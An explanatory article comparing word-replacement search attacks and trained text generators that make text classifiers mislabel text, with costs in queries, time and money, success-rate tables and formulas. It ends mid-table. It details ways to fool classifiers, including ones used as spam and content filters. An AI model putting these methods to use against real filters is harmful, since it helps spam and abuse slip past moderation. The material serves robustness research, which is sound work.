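# Word-replacement attacks and trained text generators against text classifiers: success, cost and number of examples

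## The two kinds of attack and the ways to count their cost

A text classifier is a machine learning model that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Companies use classifiers to catch spam, flag hateful comments, sort news by topic and tell good reviews from bad ones. Many classifiers also return a confidence score for each label, such as 99% positive and 1% negative for a review. An adversarial attack changes a correctly labeled text until the classifier mislabels it, although a human reader would still give it the original label. Researchers mostly use these attacks to test how robust a classifier is.

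Attacks produce the changed text in broadly two ways. A token-modification attack repeatedly replaces, inserts or deletes single words or characters and checks the classifier's output until the label changes. A learned generator is a generative language model trained or prompted to write the changed text as a whole. The classifier under attack is called the victim model, and the correctly classified text is called the original. A query is one text sent to the victim model and the one output received.

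*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a short example from movie reviews. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model from Google, labels "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changes the label to negative, with 100% confidence. An attacker who rewrites the sentence might instead write "You could not fault the actor's performance". Swapping words one at a time would be unlikely to produce this version, because the grammar and word order have changed too. The attacker would have to query the classifier to find out whether this version fools it.

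The two kinds of attack differ in how they produce text, but their results can look alike. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) trained a paraphrase model to attack text classifiers. During training, the model sometimes only replaced "hit" with "strike" in a film review.

### What a changed text must satisfy

It is easy to change a classifier's label if any edit is allowed. Replacing one word turns "This film is dreadful" into "This film is delightful", and a classifier that changes its label in response has made no mistake. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines an adversarial example as a changed text that fools the model and meets a set of constraints, each a yes-or-no test on the original and changed versions. The paper sorts the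 constraints into four kinds and illustrates them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing summer to winter breaks the constraint on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks the one on grammar. A string of typos and stray symbols exceeds the limit on how many characters may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and grammar but can break the fourth constraint, because a reader may suspect tampering.

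Which of these requirements apply depends on the attack's purpose. For instance, someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar, while an attack that relies on misspellings drops that requirement by design. Replacing a word can also preserve a text's meaning but change its correct label, as when "why" becomes "wherefore" in a task that separates modern English from Shakespeare's.

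A program has to do the testing because a search may go through thousands of versions of one text. Usually a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, is run on both the original and the changed version, and the changed version passes if the two lists are similar enough. The required similarity can be set too low. TextFooler, a well-known word-replacement attack, turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, but many people would have done the same. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

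### The four parts of a token-modification attack

Most published attacks on text modify tokens, meaning words or characters. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) surveys these attacks and classifies their parts rather than whole attacks, because many algorithms differ in only one part. The list of parts comes from Morris and colleagues, whose TextAttack software library builds attacks from interchangeable parts.

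An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it assigns a particular wrong label. When there are only two labels, as in most review datasets, the two goals are the same.

The second part is the set of allowed edits. An attack can insert, delete or reorder tokens, but replacement is by far the most popular edit, and much of the effort goes into finding good replacements. Some attacks imitate typing errors or exchange characters that look alike, such as a capital I and a small l. Others take synonyms from a thesaurus, or pick neighbouring words in an embedding, a map that places words used in similar contexts close together. Such maps also place antonyms like "east" and "west" close together, so attackers prefer a corrected version that moves antonyms apart. A language model can also suggest replacements when given the text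 with a word removed. Its suggestions fit the sentence better, but it is slower, and the attacker has to run it again for every text.

The third part is the constraints. In addition to the kinds above, many attacks have rules against changing the same word twice or changing function words like "the".

The fourth part is the search method, which decides the order in which the attack tries the edits. It is necessary because the search space, the set of all texts that the edits and constraints permit, grows enormously with length. If a text has W words and each has T possible substitutes, then, as Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, point out, the number of changed texts before any constraint removes some is

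$$(T+1)^W - 1.$$

With ten substitutes per word, the five words about the actor already give 161,050 versions. A review of 20 words gives more than 10²⁰.

TextFooler, for example, tries to make the victim assign any wrong label. It deletes each word in turn and ranks the words' importance by how far each deletion lowers the victim's confidence in the right label. Starting with the most important word, it looks up neighbours in the corrected embedding and discards those that are too distant, belong to another part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much according to the encoder. It substitutes the remaining neighbour that most lowers that confidence, then moves on to the next word until the label flips or no words are left.

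Separating the parts also explains some misleading comparisons. The TextFooler paper reported higher success than an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm, which evolves a population of candidate texts. But TextFooler required a similarity of only 0.5 between swapped words, while the older attack required 0.75. Morris and colleagues found that the genetic search was more successful when both attacks had the same constraints. TextAttack now covers 24 published attacks, and for this reason its documentation advises against comparing them in their original form.

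### A trained mapping in place of the search

A learned generator works much like a translation model, with the original text as input and the changed text as output. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues began with a model that could already paraphrase. During training, it paraphrases each training text, and the victim model scores the result. The more the victim's confidence in the right label drops, the larger the generator's reward, but a paraphrase that breaks a constraint gets no reward. Over many rounds, the generator becomes more likely to produce wordings that fool this particular victim.

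The reward thus still includes the goal and the constraints, but the model's weights replace the explicit list of edits and the search through them. After training, the generator writes 48 candidates for each original, and a program checks each one against the constraints and the victim classifier. According to Roth and colleagues, a trained model finds adversarial examples in a few milliseconds, whereas a search takes minutes or even hours. However, training can be slow and unstable, and the model may learn to write nonsense.

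A generator does not have to be specially trained. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) prompt a ready-made large language model to rewrite messages for up to eight rounds. After each attempt, they tell the model whether the classifier's label changed and whether the rewrite stayed close enough in meaning. This could also be considered a search, over whole sentences, so the distinction between the two kinds of attack is not perfectly clear.

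### What the attacker can see

The difficulty of an attack depends on how much access the attacker has to the victim model. *Learning to Attack* (2020) distinguishes four levels. At the first, the attacker has the whole model and can compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's error is to each part of the input. One forward and one backward pass through the model are then enough to rank all the words. An attacker who sees only confidence scores has to delete the words one by one to rank them, so a 200-word review needs 200 queries before the first replacement. The scores still show partial progress, such as when an edit lowers the victim's confidence from 99% to 70%. An attacker who sees only the label learns nothing until the label changes, and *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) ranks this case as the most challenging. At the fourth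 level, the blind attack, the attacker gets no feedback while writing. The same levels apply to whole-sentence rewriting, where *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) counts ordinary paraphrasing models as blind attacks.

Researchers disagree about which level is realistic. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, say that most real-world services return no confidence scores. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues defend their use of scores by pointing out that most models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, return them. Both may well be right, because the first claim is about commercial services and the second is about models that anyone can download.

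Guo and colleagues found that, with few queries, label-only attacks succeeded more often than TextFooler, even though TextFooler uses the classifier's confidence scores. Given 50 queries per movie review, TextFooler fooled a BERT classifier on 13.69% of the reviews, while the label-only attacks reached 90.66%. This is probably because TextFooler uses its first queries to rank words, whereas the label-only attacks first replace words at random until the label flips and only then try to improve the text. The label-only attacks produced lower-quality examples, changing between 14% and 31% of the words, compared with about 11% for TextFooler. When ten volunteers labelled label-only examples made with 100 queries, they agreed with the original label only 63% to 70% of the time.

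An attacker can also develop adversarial texts on stand-in models and send only the results to the victim classifier, hoping that texts that fool one classifier will fool another. The attack in *SEP-Attack* (2026) does this and uses a tenth as many queries as methods that search on the victim directly.

### What the attack success rate measures

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attacked originals for which it finds at least one adversarial example. Texts that the classifier already gets wrong do not count as originals. The success rate is easy to confuse with the classifier's accuracy after the attack. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 reviews and the attack succeeds on 72 of those 90. The success rate is 80% (72 of 90), and the accuracy after the attack is 18% (18 of 100).

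The words "at least one" matter a good deal here. Write sᵢ for the number of adversarial examples that an attack finds for original i, out of N originals. The success rate counts how often sᵢ is at least 1, while the yield per original is the average of sᵢ itself:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge 1], \qquad \text{yield} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i.$$

If an attack finds one example for each of 80 originals out of 100, its success rate is 80% and its yield is 0.8. If it finds 20 for each of those 80, its success rate is still 80%, but its yield is 16. The trained paraphraser of Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues succeeded on 85.5% of the film reviews they tested, and on average 19.6 of its 48 candidates worked, though some were near-duplicates. The word-level attacks they compared it with returned at most one example per original. This limit comes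 from how TextAttack is set up and is not inherent to word-level attacks, but Roth and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied how a search could find further examples efficiently.

A success rate also depends on the query budget, the largest number of queries that the attack may make for one original. A rate measured at a single budget can therefore hide how the attack performs at others. In the experiments of *TextHacker* (2022), two searches that maintain a population of candidates did poorly on long film reviews with up to 2,000 queries but improved rapidly with more.

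### The units of cost

Queries are the most common unit of cost, for good reason. Each one may cost money, the classifier's operator can block a user who sends too many in a short time, and many nearly identical texts may reveal the attack. A sensible query budget depends on the length of the text. Guo and colleagues allowed 50 to 150 queries for reviews of about 20 words, and 400 to 1,000 for reviews of about 215. Yoo, Morris and colleagues also use the number of queries to estimate running time, though the estimate is imperfect.

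| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Texts sent to the victim model | Helper models, the length of each text, often the training |
| Helper passes | Runs of sentence encoders, grammar checkers and other auxiliary models | The victim's own work, and how large each helper is |
| Generated tokens | Pieces of text that a language model writes | The text it takes in, and the constraint checks |
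| Seconds | Elapsed time | The hardware, and how much of it ran in parallel |
| GPU-hours | Hours multiplied by the number of graphics processors | The type of processor, and fees for outside services |
| Money | Fees or rent actually paid | Computation on machines the attacker already owns |

Even a plain count of queries can mislead if it leaves out failed attacks, which tend to use more queries. Yoo and colleagues average over successful attacks only. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60 original texts with 50 queries each and gives up on another 40 after 200 queries each. The average over successes is 50 queries, but the attack used 11,000 in total, or about 183 for each success.

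Timings in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) show how much helper models can add to an attack's running time. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 film reviews. Ranking the words by gradients instead of deletions reduced this to 8,760 seconds, a saving that a query count would partly reflect. The paper's own attack, which also uses a lighter sentence encoder, took 5,988 seconds. The lighter encoder speeds up the constraint checks, but a query count doesn't include that saving or the up to 9 GB of graphics memory that the original encoder occupies. Running time also depends on how well the program is written. In TextAttack, storing answers to texts that the search had already tried made one genetic algorithm five times faster.

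With commercial language models the bill depends on tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure text. *SNAPRAG* (2026) concerns a different kind of attack, one that extracts documents from a question-answering system, but its bookkeeping carries over. With I and O for the tokens going in and out, p for the price per million tokens, v for the victim and a for the attacker's own language model, the charge is

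$$C = \frac{p_{v,i}I_v + p_{v,o}O_v + p_{a,i}I_a + p_{a,o}O_a}{10^6}.$$

Suppose the victim model and the attacker's model both have hypothetical prices of $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. Fifty queries of 100 tokens each, with one-token answers, cost about one cent. If the attacker's model wrote those 50 texts one at a time, using a 200-token prompt and producing 30 tokens for each, that adds 3.2 cents. The query count then leaves out three quarters of the total cost. In some of *SNAPRAG*'s comparisons, the attack with fewer queries had a slightly higher cost for the victim model because the answers were longer.

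Prices also differ between victim models. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), which attacks models that interpret images, the same 121 queries per image cost an estimated $0.154 on GPT-5 and $0.213 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sending them to a stand-in model on the attackers' own machine incurred no fee but still used computing time. Sultana and colleagues report both dollars and GPU-hours for their rewriting attack. The more elaborate version cost $0.070 per original on GPT-4o, or used 0.117 GPU-hours (about seven minutes on one GPU) on a Llama model that they ran themselves. The simpler version cost $0.015 or used 0.025 GPU-hours. The ratio between the versions is nearly the same in both units, but converting GPU-hours to dollars requires a price for the hardware.

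### Costs paid once and costs paid per original

All the costs of Sultana and colleagues' method recur with each original, as do nearly all the costs of a word search. An attacker can prepare lists of neighbouring words in advance, as Yoo and Qi did, but must repeat the ranking, queries and similarity checks for each text. A trained generator has a large initial cost and a small cost per original. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues trained theirs for about 4 to 64 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the settings, and then used 48 queries per original. If F is the cost of training and c the cost per original, n originals cost F + cn, so the average falls as n grows.

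The figure of 48 queries does not include those used in training. On the film reviews, the generator wrote one paraphrase of each of 2,972 training texts in every pass through the data, for at most 100 passes. At one query per paraphrase, a full-length run takes 297,200 queries, not counting any used for validation. That would add more than 800 queries per review if spread over the 359 reviews in the test set, but less than one if spread over a million reviews.

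## Word-replacement search: five algorithms compared on equal terms

An attacker who does not train a generator has to run a new search for every text, and the amount of computation depends on how the search chooses its edits. Yoo and colleagues measured this by running five search algorithms on the same victim classifiers and texts, with the same substitute words and constraints, so that no algorithm would look better just because its constraints were looser.

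Yoo and colleagues attacked two classifiers, BERT and an LSTM (an older type of neural network that processes text one word at a time). They attacked both on 1,000 Yelp reviews, which are mostly long, and on 500 movie reviews of about a sentence each. They also attacked BERT on 1,000 examples from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

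Each attack ran in three search spaces, which differ mainly in their source of substitutes: the corrected word embedding, WordNet (a database of English synonyms) or HowNet (a knowledge base that breaks word meanings down into basic units). Every substitute had to be the same part of speech as the word it replaced, and the whole text had to score at least 0.9 on an automatic measure of similarity. In the embedding space, the two words also needed a similarity of at least 0.9. No algorithm could change the same word twice.

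### How each algorithm uses its queries

All five algorithms use the victim's confidence scores, rating a changed text higher when the victim is less confident in the right label. We can compare the number of queries they need on a review with 20 words (W) and 10 permitted substitutes for each word (T). Testing every combination would take 11²⁰ − 1 queries, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰.

The cheapest of the five is greedy search with word importance ranking. TextFooler, which goes down its ranked list of words once, is an attack of this kind. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, define the importance of a word w in a text X as the confidence in the right label Y that the victim loses when the word is missing:

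$$I(w) = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w}).$$

If deleting a word lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.7, its importance is 0.2. If the deletion also changes the label, the attack adds the confidence that the wrong label gains. With two labels, a fall from 0.9 to 0.4 therefore counts as 1.0, because the wrong label gains 0.5. In the example, the ranking takes 20 queries and the substitutes take at most 200, for a total of at most 220. The total grows with W × T.

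Yoo and colleagues tried several ways of ranking words. Whether they deleted a word or replaced it with a placeholder made little difference. PWWS ranking multiplies a word's importance by the best result any of its substitutes achieves, so it must test every substitute before making the first replacement. The researchers also ranked words by gradients and, as a control, in random order.

In each round, plain greedy search tests every substitute for every unchanged word and keeps the single best replacement, so it needs no ranking. The first round takes 200 queries, the next 190, and so on down to 10, for a total of 2,100. The number of queries grows with W² × T. These queries let the search compare actual replacements in the current text. A ranking by deletion can put a word with no useful substitute at the top, and it isn't updated after other words change.

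Beam search keeps the best b texts after each round instead of one. With b = 8, the first round still takes 200 queries because it starts from one text, but each later round tests replacements in eight texts. The total is at most 200 + 8 × 1,900 = 15,400 queries, and it grows with b × W² × T. The wider search can find two replacements that work well together even if neither was the best on its own.

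These totals assume that the search changes every word, and most successful attacks stop much earlier. If three replacements are enough, ranking needs at most 50 queries, greedy search 570 and beam search 3,160.

The genetic algorithm maintains a population of 60 changed texts (p) for up to 20 rounds (g). It starts with copies of the original and replaces one random word in each. In every round, it picks pairs of texts, favouring those with better scores, and builds a new text from each pair by taking each word from one parent or the other. It then replaces a random word in the new text with the best substitute. The number of queries grows with g × p × T, which doesn't depend on the length of the text, and is about 12,000 here.

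Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) also maintains 60 texts for up to 20 rounds. It mixes each text with the best version of that text so far and with the best version in the whole population, so replacements that have worked gradually accumulate in the texts. It also makes random replacements, but scores every possible replacement in a text before drawing one. The number of queries therefore depends on W again. It grows with g × p × W × T and can reach 240,000 in the example.

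### What the extra queries achieve

The table shows the results for BERT on Yelp with unlimited queries. The query figures leave out failed attacks, which matters most in the embedding space, where most attacks failed. Yoo and colleagues calculated the share of words changed using only reviews on which every algorithm had succeeded.

| Algorithm | Success, HowNet | Queries, HowNet | Words changed, HowNet | Success, embedding | Queries, embedding |
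|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.3% | 279 | 7.5% | 29.9% | 61 |
| Ranking by deletion | 91.9% | 364 | 5.1% | 33.7% | 189 |
| Ranking by PWWS | 95.1% | 1,300 | 3.1% | 35.3% | 259 |
| Greedy | 93.2% | 3,668 | 2.5% | 39.5% | 810 |
| Beam, width 4 | 95.0% | 10,766 | 2.5% | 42.0% | 2,857 |
| Beam, width 8 | 95.6% | 19,810 | 2.4% | 42.7% | 5,546 |
| Genetic | 89.3% | 11,015 | 4.2% | 37.6% | 5,098 |
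| PSO | 96.6% | 62,346 | 6.1% | 47.2% | 20,279 |

With HowNet substitutes, small gains in success soon require many more queries. Ranking by deletion succeeds on 91.9% of the reviews with 364 queries. Beam search with width 8 raises the success rate by 3.7 percentage points but uses 54 times as many queries. PSO adds one more point and uses three times as many queries as the beam search. Across nearly all the experiments, PSO needed 6.3 times as many queries as this beam search, and its success rate was only 1.2% higher on average.

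Beam search's extra queries do improve the text, though. It changed about half as many words as ranking by deletion, and its texts were more fluent. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, rose by 21% with beam search, 46% with ranking and 62% with PSO, which used the most queries. Someone who needs natural-sounding examples therefore has a reason to accept the extra queries of beam search that doesn't show up in the success rates.

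The genetic algorithm is hard to recommend. It used more queries than beam search with width 8 in 11 of the 15 experiments, and had a higher success rate in only one.

Yoo and colleagues were also sceptical of PWWS. Greedy search beat it by 2.5% on average, and in 8 of the 15 experiments, all on short texts, PWWS used more queries than greedy search. But on Yelp, PWWS always used less than half as many queries, and with HowNet substitutes it also fooled BERT more often. PWWS therefore looks like a reasonable compromise for long texts.

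On short movie reviews, ranking by deletion fell much further behind greedy search. With HowNet substitutes, ranking by deletion fooled BERT on 53.6% of reviews with 59 queries per review, while greedy search fooled it on 78.6% with 214. On SNLI with substitutes from the embedding, greedy search needed only 7 queries against 22 for ranking, because so few words had a permitted substitute that testing them all took fewer queries than ranking the words first.

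### Why the search space matters more

The choice of algorithm mattered much less than the choice of search space. Ranking by deletion fooled BERT on 91.9% of Yelp reviews with substitutes from HowNet, but on the same reviews it succeeded only 54.3% of the time with WordNet and 33.7% with the embedding.

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, examined why the embedding space was so restrictive. They found that the average word has only 0.72 neighbours with a similarity of 0.9 or more. Among words with at least one such neighbour, the average is still only 2.63, and the other constraints remove some of these, so a search has few replacements to choose from and can hardly choose badly.

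A method written to test this visits the words in random order and tries a random permitted replacement for each. It keeps the replacement if the classifier's confidence falls, and may go through the text several times. On movie reviews, it fooled BERT 17.3% of the time with about 15 queries, compared with 17.0% and about 30 queries for ranking by deletion.

Berger and colleagues then removed all the constraints and let the attacks use any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours. Ranking's success rate rose from 17.0% to 99.8%, with 148 queries on average. Random sampling reached 98.7% with only 16 queries, but changed 37.5% of the words, compared with 16.4% for ranking. A review with over a third of its words replaced by unfiltered neighbours probably no longer means the same thing. Berger and colleagues concluded that the victim classifiers were too easy to fool and the constraints too strict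 for a meaningful comparison of search methods.

This seems right for the short texts they tested, but less so for long ones. On Yelp, PSO succeeded on 47.2% of reviews in the same strict embedding space, against 33.7% for ranking by deletion. Long reviews probably contain enough replaceable words that it matters which are replaced together. Random sampling also did poorly on long IMDB movie reviews in *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 62.8%, while the paper's own search lowered it to 11.7% with four times as many queries.

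### Query budgets and the length of the text

Unlimited queries are unrealistic in most settings, so Yoo and colleagues also calculated success rates under limits of up to 20,000 queries on Yelp and 3,000 on the shorter texts. On both kinds of review, ranking succeeded most often when queries were scarce, but greedy and beam search overtook it as the limit rose. The genetic algorithm and PSO were less successful. With very few queries, even a random order beat ranking by deletion, because the ranking itself uses queries. On SNLI, ranking didn't make up for those initial queries, and other algorithms used theirs more efficiently.

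The longer the text, the more queries ranking saves over greedy and beam search, because its query count grows in proportion to the number of words, while theirs grows with the square. Against BERT, the ranking attack TextFooler by Jin and colleagues needed an average of 166 queries for movie reviews of about 20 words, 827 for Yelp reviews of 152 words and 4,403 for news articles of 885 words. The articles are 44 times as long as the movie reviews but took only 27 times as many queries. With quadratic growth, they would have taken almost 2,000 times as many. The classification tasks also differ, but the gap is far too large for that to change the conclusion.

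TextFooler remained effective on long texts. It reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on the movie reviews and from 97.8% to 19.3% on the articles, where the task was to detect fake news.

Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranking for longer ones. If the number of queries doesn't matter, they suggest beam search or PSO for long texts too.

### Searches that need fewer queries

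A ranking attack uses queries to order the words and to test substitutes. BufferSearch, from 2023, reduces the number of queries used for testing. Lv and colleagues noticed that the same words recur when an attack covers many texts, yet TextFooler tests all their substitutes again each time. BufferSearch records how much each replacement in earlier texts lowered the victim's confidence. When a word recurs, BufferSearch sorts the known substitutes by average effect and takes the one at the 30% mark as a benchmark. It then queries the victim only about substitutes that beat this benchmark in a statistical test. In the 20-word example, the maximum would fall from 220 queries to about 80 if the record already covered every word.

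The actual savings were smaller. Across three victim classifiers and three datasets, BufferSearch used 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler on average. For BERT on short movie reviews, BufferSearch used 86 queries and left accuracy at 10.5%, compared with 145 queries and 9.5% for TextFooler. With tight query budgets, BufferSearch fooled the classifiers on several times as many texts as TextFooler did, but this advantage disappeared as the budgets grew.

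Most searches start from scratch on each text. BufferSearch keeps a record of information from earlier texts, which makes it a little like a trained generator, and an attacker with only a few texts would gain little from it. However, the record doesn't have to be huge. When Lv and colleagues built it from 10,000 texts instead of 1,000, the results improved only slightly.

Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, reduce the number of queries needed for the ranking. They first remove whole sentences to find the one that most affects the victim's prediction, split that sentence further if it is long, and only then test single words. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, this lowered the average number of queries per IMDB review from 425 to 362 and the success rate from 99% to 98%.

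That is a saving of 15%. The paper reports savings of up to 25.82%, but its example, a drop from 484 queries to 362, is measured against an older method that repeatedly halves the text. That method was less efficient here than ordinary ranking. The benefit also varies between victim models. Against GPT-2 on IMDB, splitting by sentence cut the number of queries from 593 to 428 and raised the success rate from 90% to 98%. Against T5 on Yelp, it needed more queries than ordinary ranking and succeeded less often.

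### Searching with labels alone

LBA, which Guo and colleagues published in July 2026, starts by replacing random words until the label changes, as other label-only attacks do. It then restores some of the original words and repeatedly proposes a different synonym for one of the changed words.

LBA estimates how promising each proposal is to decide whether to send it to the victim. The estimate combines how often changes at that position have flipped the label so far with a score for the quality of the text. Half of the quality score depends on how few words have changed, a quarter on similarity in meaning, and the rest on grammar and fluency. The decision is partly random, so LBA occasionally pursues a less promising proposal. Unlike a greedy search, it can also return to a word it has already replaced. Rejected proposals use no queries but still take computing time, because LBA runs a sentence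 encoder, a grammar checker and a language model on each one.

These are the success rates against BERT at three query budgets for each kind of text:

| Texts | Average length | Query budgets | TextFooler | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 20 words | 50 / 100 / 150 | 13.7% / 51.9% / 73.2% | 90.7% / 93.6% / 94.6% |
| AG News | 43 words | 100 / 200 / 300 | 16.1% / 36.2% / 55.9% | 78.0% / 86.0% / 87.7% |
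| Yelp reviews | 152 words | 200 / 400 / 600 | 32.2% / 63.0% / 80.1% | 97.1% / 99.4% / 99.6% |
| IMDB reviews | 215 words | 400 / 700 / 1,000 | 40.3% / 66.0% / 75.0% | 87.3% / 88.8% / 93.3% |

Guo and colleagues gave LBA and four other label-only attacks the same random start, and all five had identical success rates, so the high rates are not specific to LBA. LBA differs in the quality of the text it produces. With 200 queries per Yelp review, it changed 8.2% of the words, compared with 17.2% for the next best label-only attack. TextFooler changed 7.7%, but only in the third of reviews on which it succeeded, which were probably the easier ones.

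The wording can still be odd. In one restaurant review, LBA changed "top notch" service to "top buttocks". But human volunteers gave LBA's versions of the long IMDB reviews the original label 90.6% of the time.

Larger language models were also vulnerable when Guo and colleagues used them as classifiers. LBA fooled a GPT-4o model on 71.7% of movie reviews with 50 queries per review, and on 50.7% of Yelp reviews with 200 queries per review. It had to change around a fifth of the words, clearly more than it changed to fool BERT. GPT-4o was the most capable model attacked in these tests, but it is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the results may not carry over to them.

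Label-only attacks succeed much less often when the number of changed words is tightly limited. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such attacks with 100 queries per text. One of them, LeapAttack, had a success rate of only 37.6%, with 5.0% of the words changed. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, it fooled BERT on 93.6% of movie reviews with the same number of queries, but changed 17.0% of the words. Liang and colleagues discard texts in which too many words have changed, and this probably explains most of the gap.

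Their own attack, PivotAttack, looks for a small group of words that keeps the label stable when the rest of the text varies. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", this group is "great" and "character". The attack then replaces words in the group with synonyms. It was the most successful of the eight attacks on movie reviews, at 47.5%. On Yelp, it fooled BERT on 9.7% of the reviews and changed 1% of the words. LBA reached 97.1% on the same dataset, but used twice as many queries and changed eight times as many words.

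## An early trained generator that writes adversarial reviews from scratch

The first trained generators rewrote existing texts, as word-replacement searches do, but their training often went wrong. *DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (Wong, 2017) trained an LSTM to rewrite spam to get it past a spam filter. The reward combined the filter's confidence that the new email was harmless with a measure of its similarity to the original. In every run, the output degenerated into repeated, meaningless words within one to four passes through the training data. Some outputs were strings of business jargon such as "hourahead calculation terminated agenda ebiz". The filter, trained on emails from the energy company Enron, rated these strings as harmless, but they had nothing to do with the original spam. The more faithful rewrites mostly failed to fool the filter. One of them raised the filter's confidence that the email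 was harmless ten-thousandfold, but only to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces samples while another learns to tell them from real data. Their system maps a sentence to a point in a continuous space, samples points around it and turns each one back into a sentence. It samples further out until the victim classifier's label changes. This search eventually succeeds, but the sentence it finds can have a different meaning from the original. The sentences sampled around "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" include "A man is playing with an elephant". Zhao and colleagues trained the text version on sentences of at most ten words, and they had to balance the sizes of the networks carefully to keep the training from collapsing.

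Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, had more success. They first trained their generator on five million pairs of paraphrases, with some misspellings added, and then rewarded it for fooling the victim. It lowered a classifier's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 89.95% to 18.5%, while an attack that misspells important words lowered it to 28.13%. Without the reward, the same generator reduced accuracy by only 38% of its original value. Human readers gave the successful rewrites the original label 94.6% of the time. The results were again sensitive to the balance of the reward, and the text began to drift from the original when the generator was rewarded only for fooling the victim.

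*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a generator that can rewrite a given review or write a new one from only a class, positive or negative. If the chosen class is negative, the aim is a review that people read as negative but the victim classifier labels as positive.

### How the generator works

The generator is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a review into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the review from that code, one word at a time. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the system then draws the code z at random:

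$$z = \mu + \sigma \circ \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here ε is a list of random numbers from a standard bell curve, and the circle means that each is multiplied by its own spread. The training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$L_{VAE} = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(x \mid z)] + \alpha \, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

The first term is large when the decoder gives the words of the original review x a low probability. The second is large when the encoder's codes are distributed very differently from the standard bell curve. This term makes it possible to write a review without an original, because if the codes of real reviews follow that curve, a code drawn from it at random will probably also decode into something like a review.

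The decoder receives the chosen class along with the code. *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, from 2017, had already used a VAE in this way to write sentences with a chosen sentiment. The decoder in such models often learns to predict each word from the words before it, without using the code. During training, Ren and colleagues countered this by gradually raising α from 0 to 1 and randomly hiding some of the preceding words.

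So far, nothing in the model is adversarial. To make it so, Ren and colleagues added a loss that depends on the victim's confidence in the wrong label, y_t:

$$L_{adv} = -\log P_{victim}(y_t).$$

This loss is 2.3 if the victim gives the wrong label a probability of 10%, and 0.1 if it gives it 90%. The gradients of the loss show how to change the decoder so that its texts fool the victim more often. But picking a word is an all-or-nothing choice, and gradients cannot pass through it, so during training the victim receives a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, with almost all the weight on one word.

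With only these two losses, the generator could simply write positive reviews when the chosen class is negative, and the victim would be right to label them as positive. Ren and colleagues therefore added a discriminator for each class, a small network that estimates whether a text is a real review of that class or a generated one. For class k, with real reviews x and generated texts x′, the discriminator D_k is trained to increase

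$$L_{disc}^{k} = \mathbb{E}[\log D_k(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D_k(x'))],$$

while the generator is trained to decrease it by writing texts that look real. This protects the label only indirectly. The negative discriminator never has to decide whether a text is negative, but a text full of praise would stand out among real negative reviews.

The generator's full loss adds the three parts together:

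$$L_{joint} = L_{VAE} + \phi L_{adv} + \sum_k L_{disc}^{k}.$$

The weight φ controls the importance of fooling the victim relative to the other goals. Ren and colleagues first trained the VAE and the victim separately, then froze the victim and updated the discriminators and the generator in turn.

### Rewriting existing reviews

To compare the generator with earlier attacks, Ren and colleagues used it to rewrite existing movie reviews, short ones from Rotten Tomatoes and longer ones from IMDB. The target classifier was TextCNN, a small convolutional network.

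| Attack | Success, Rotten Tomatoes | Success, IMDB | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to 10% of words | 1.5% | 1.3% | not reported |
| FGSM (gradient method) | 25.7% | 36.2% | 0.7 |
| DeepFool (gradient method) | 28.5% | 23.9% | not reported |
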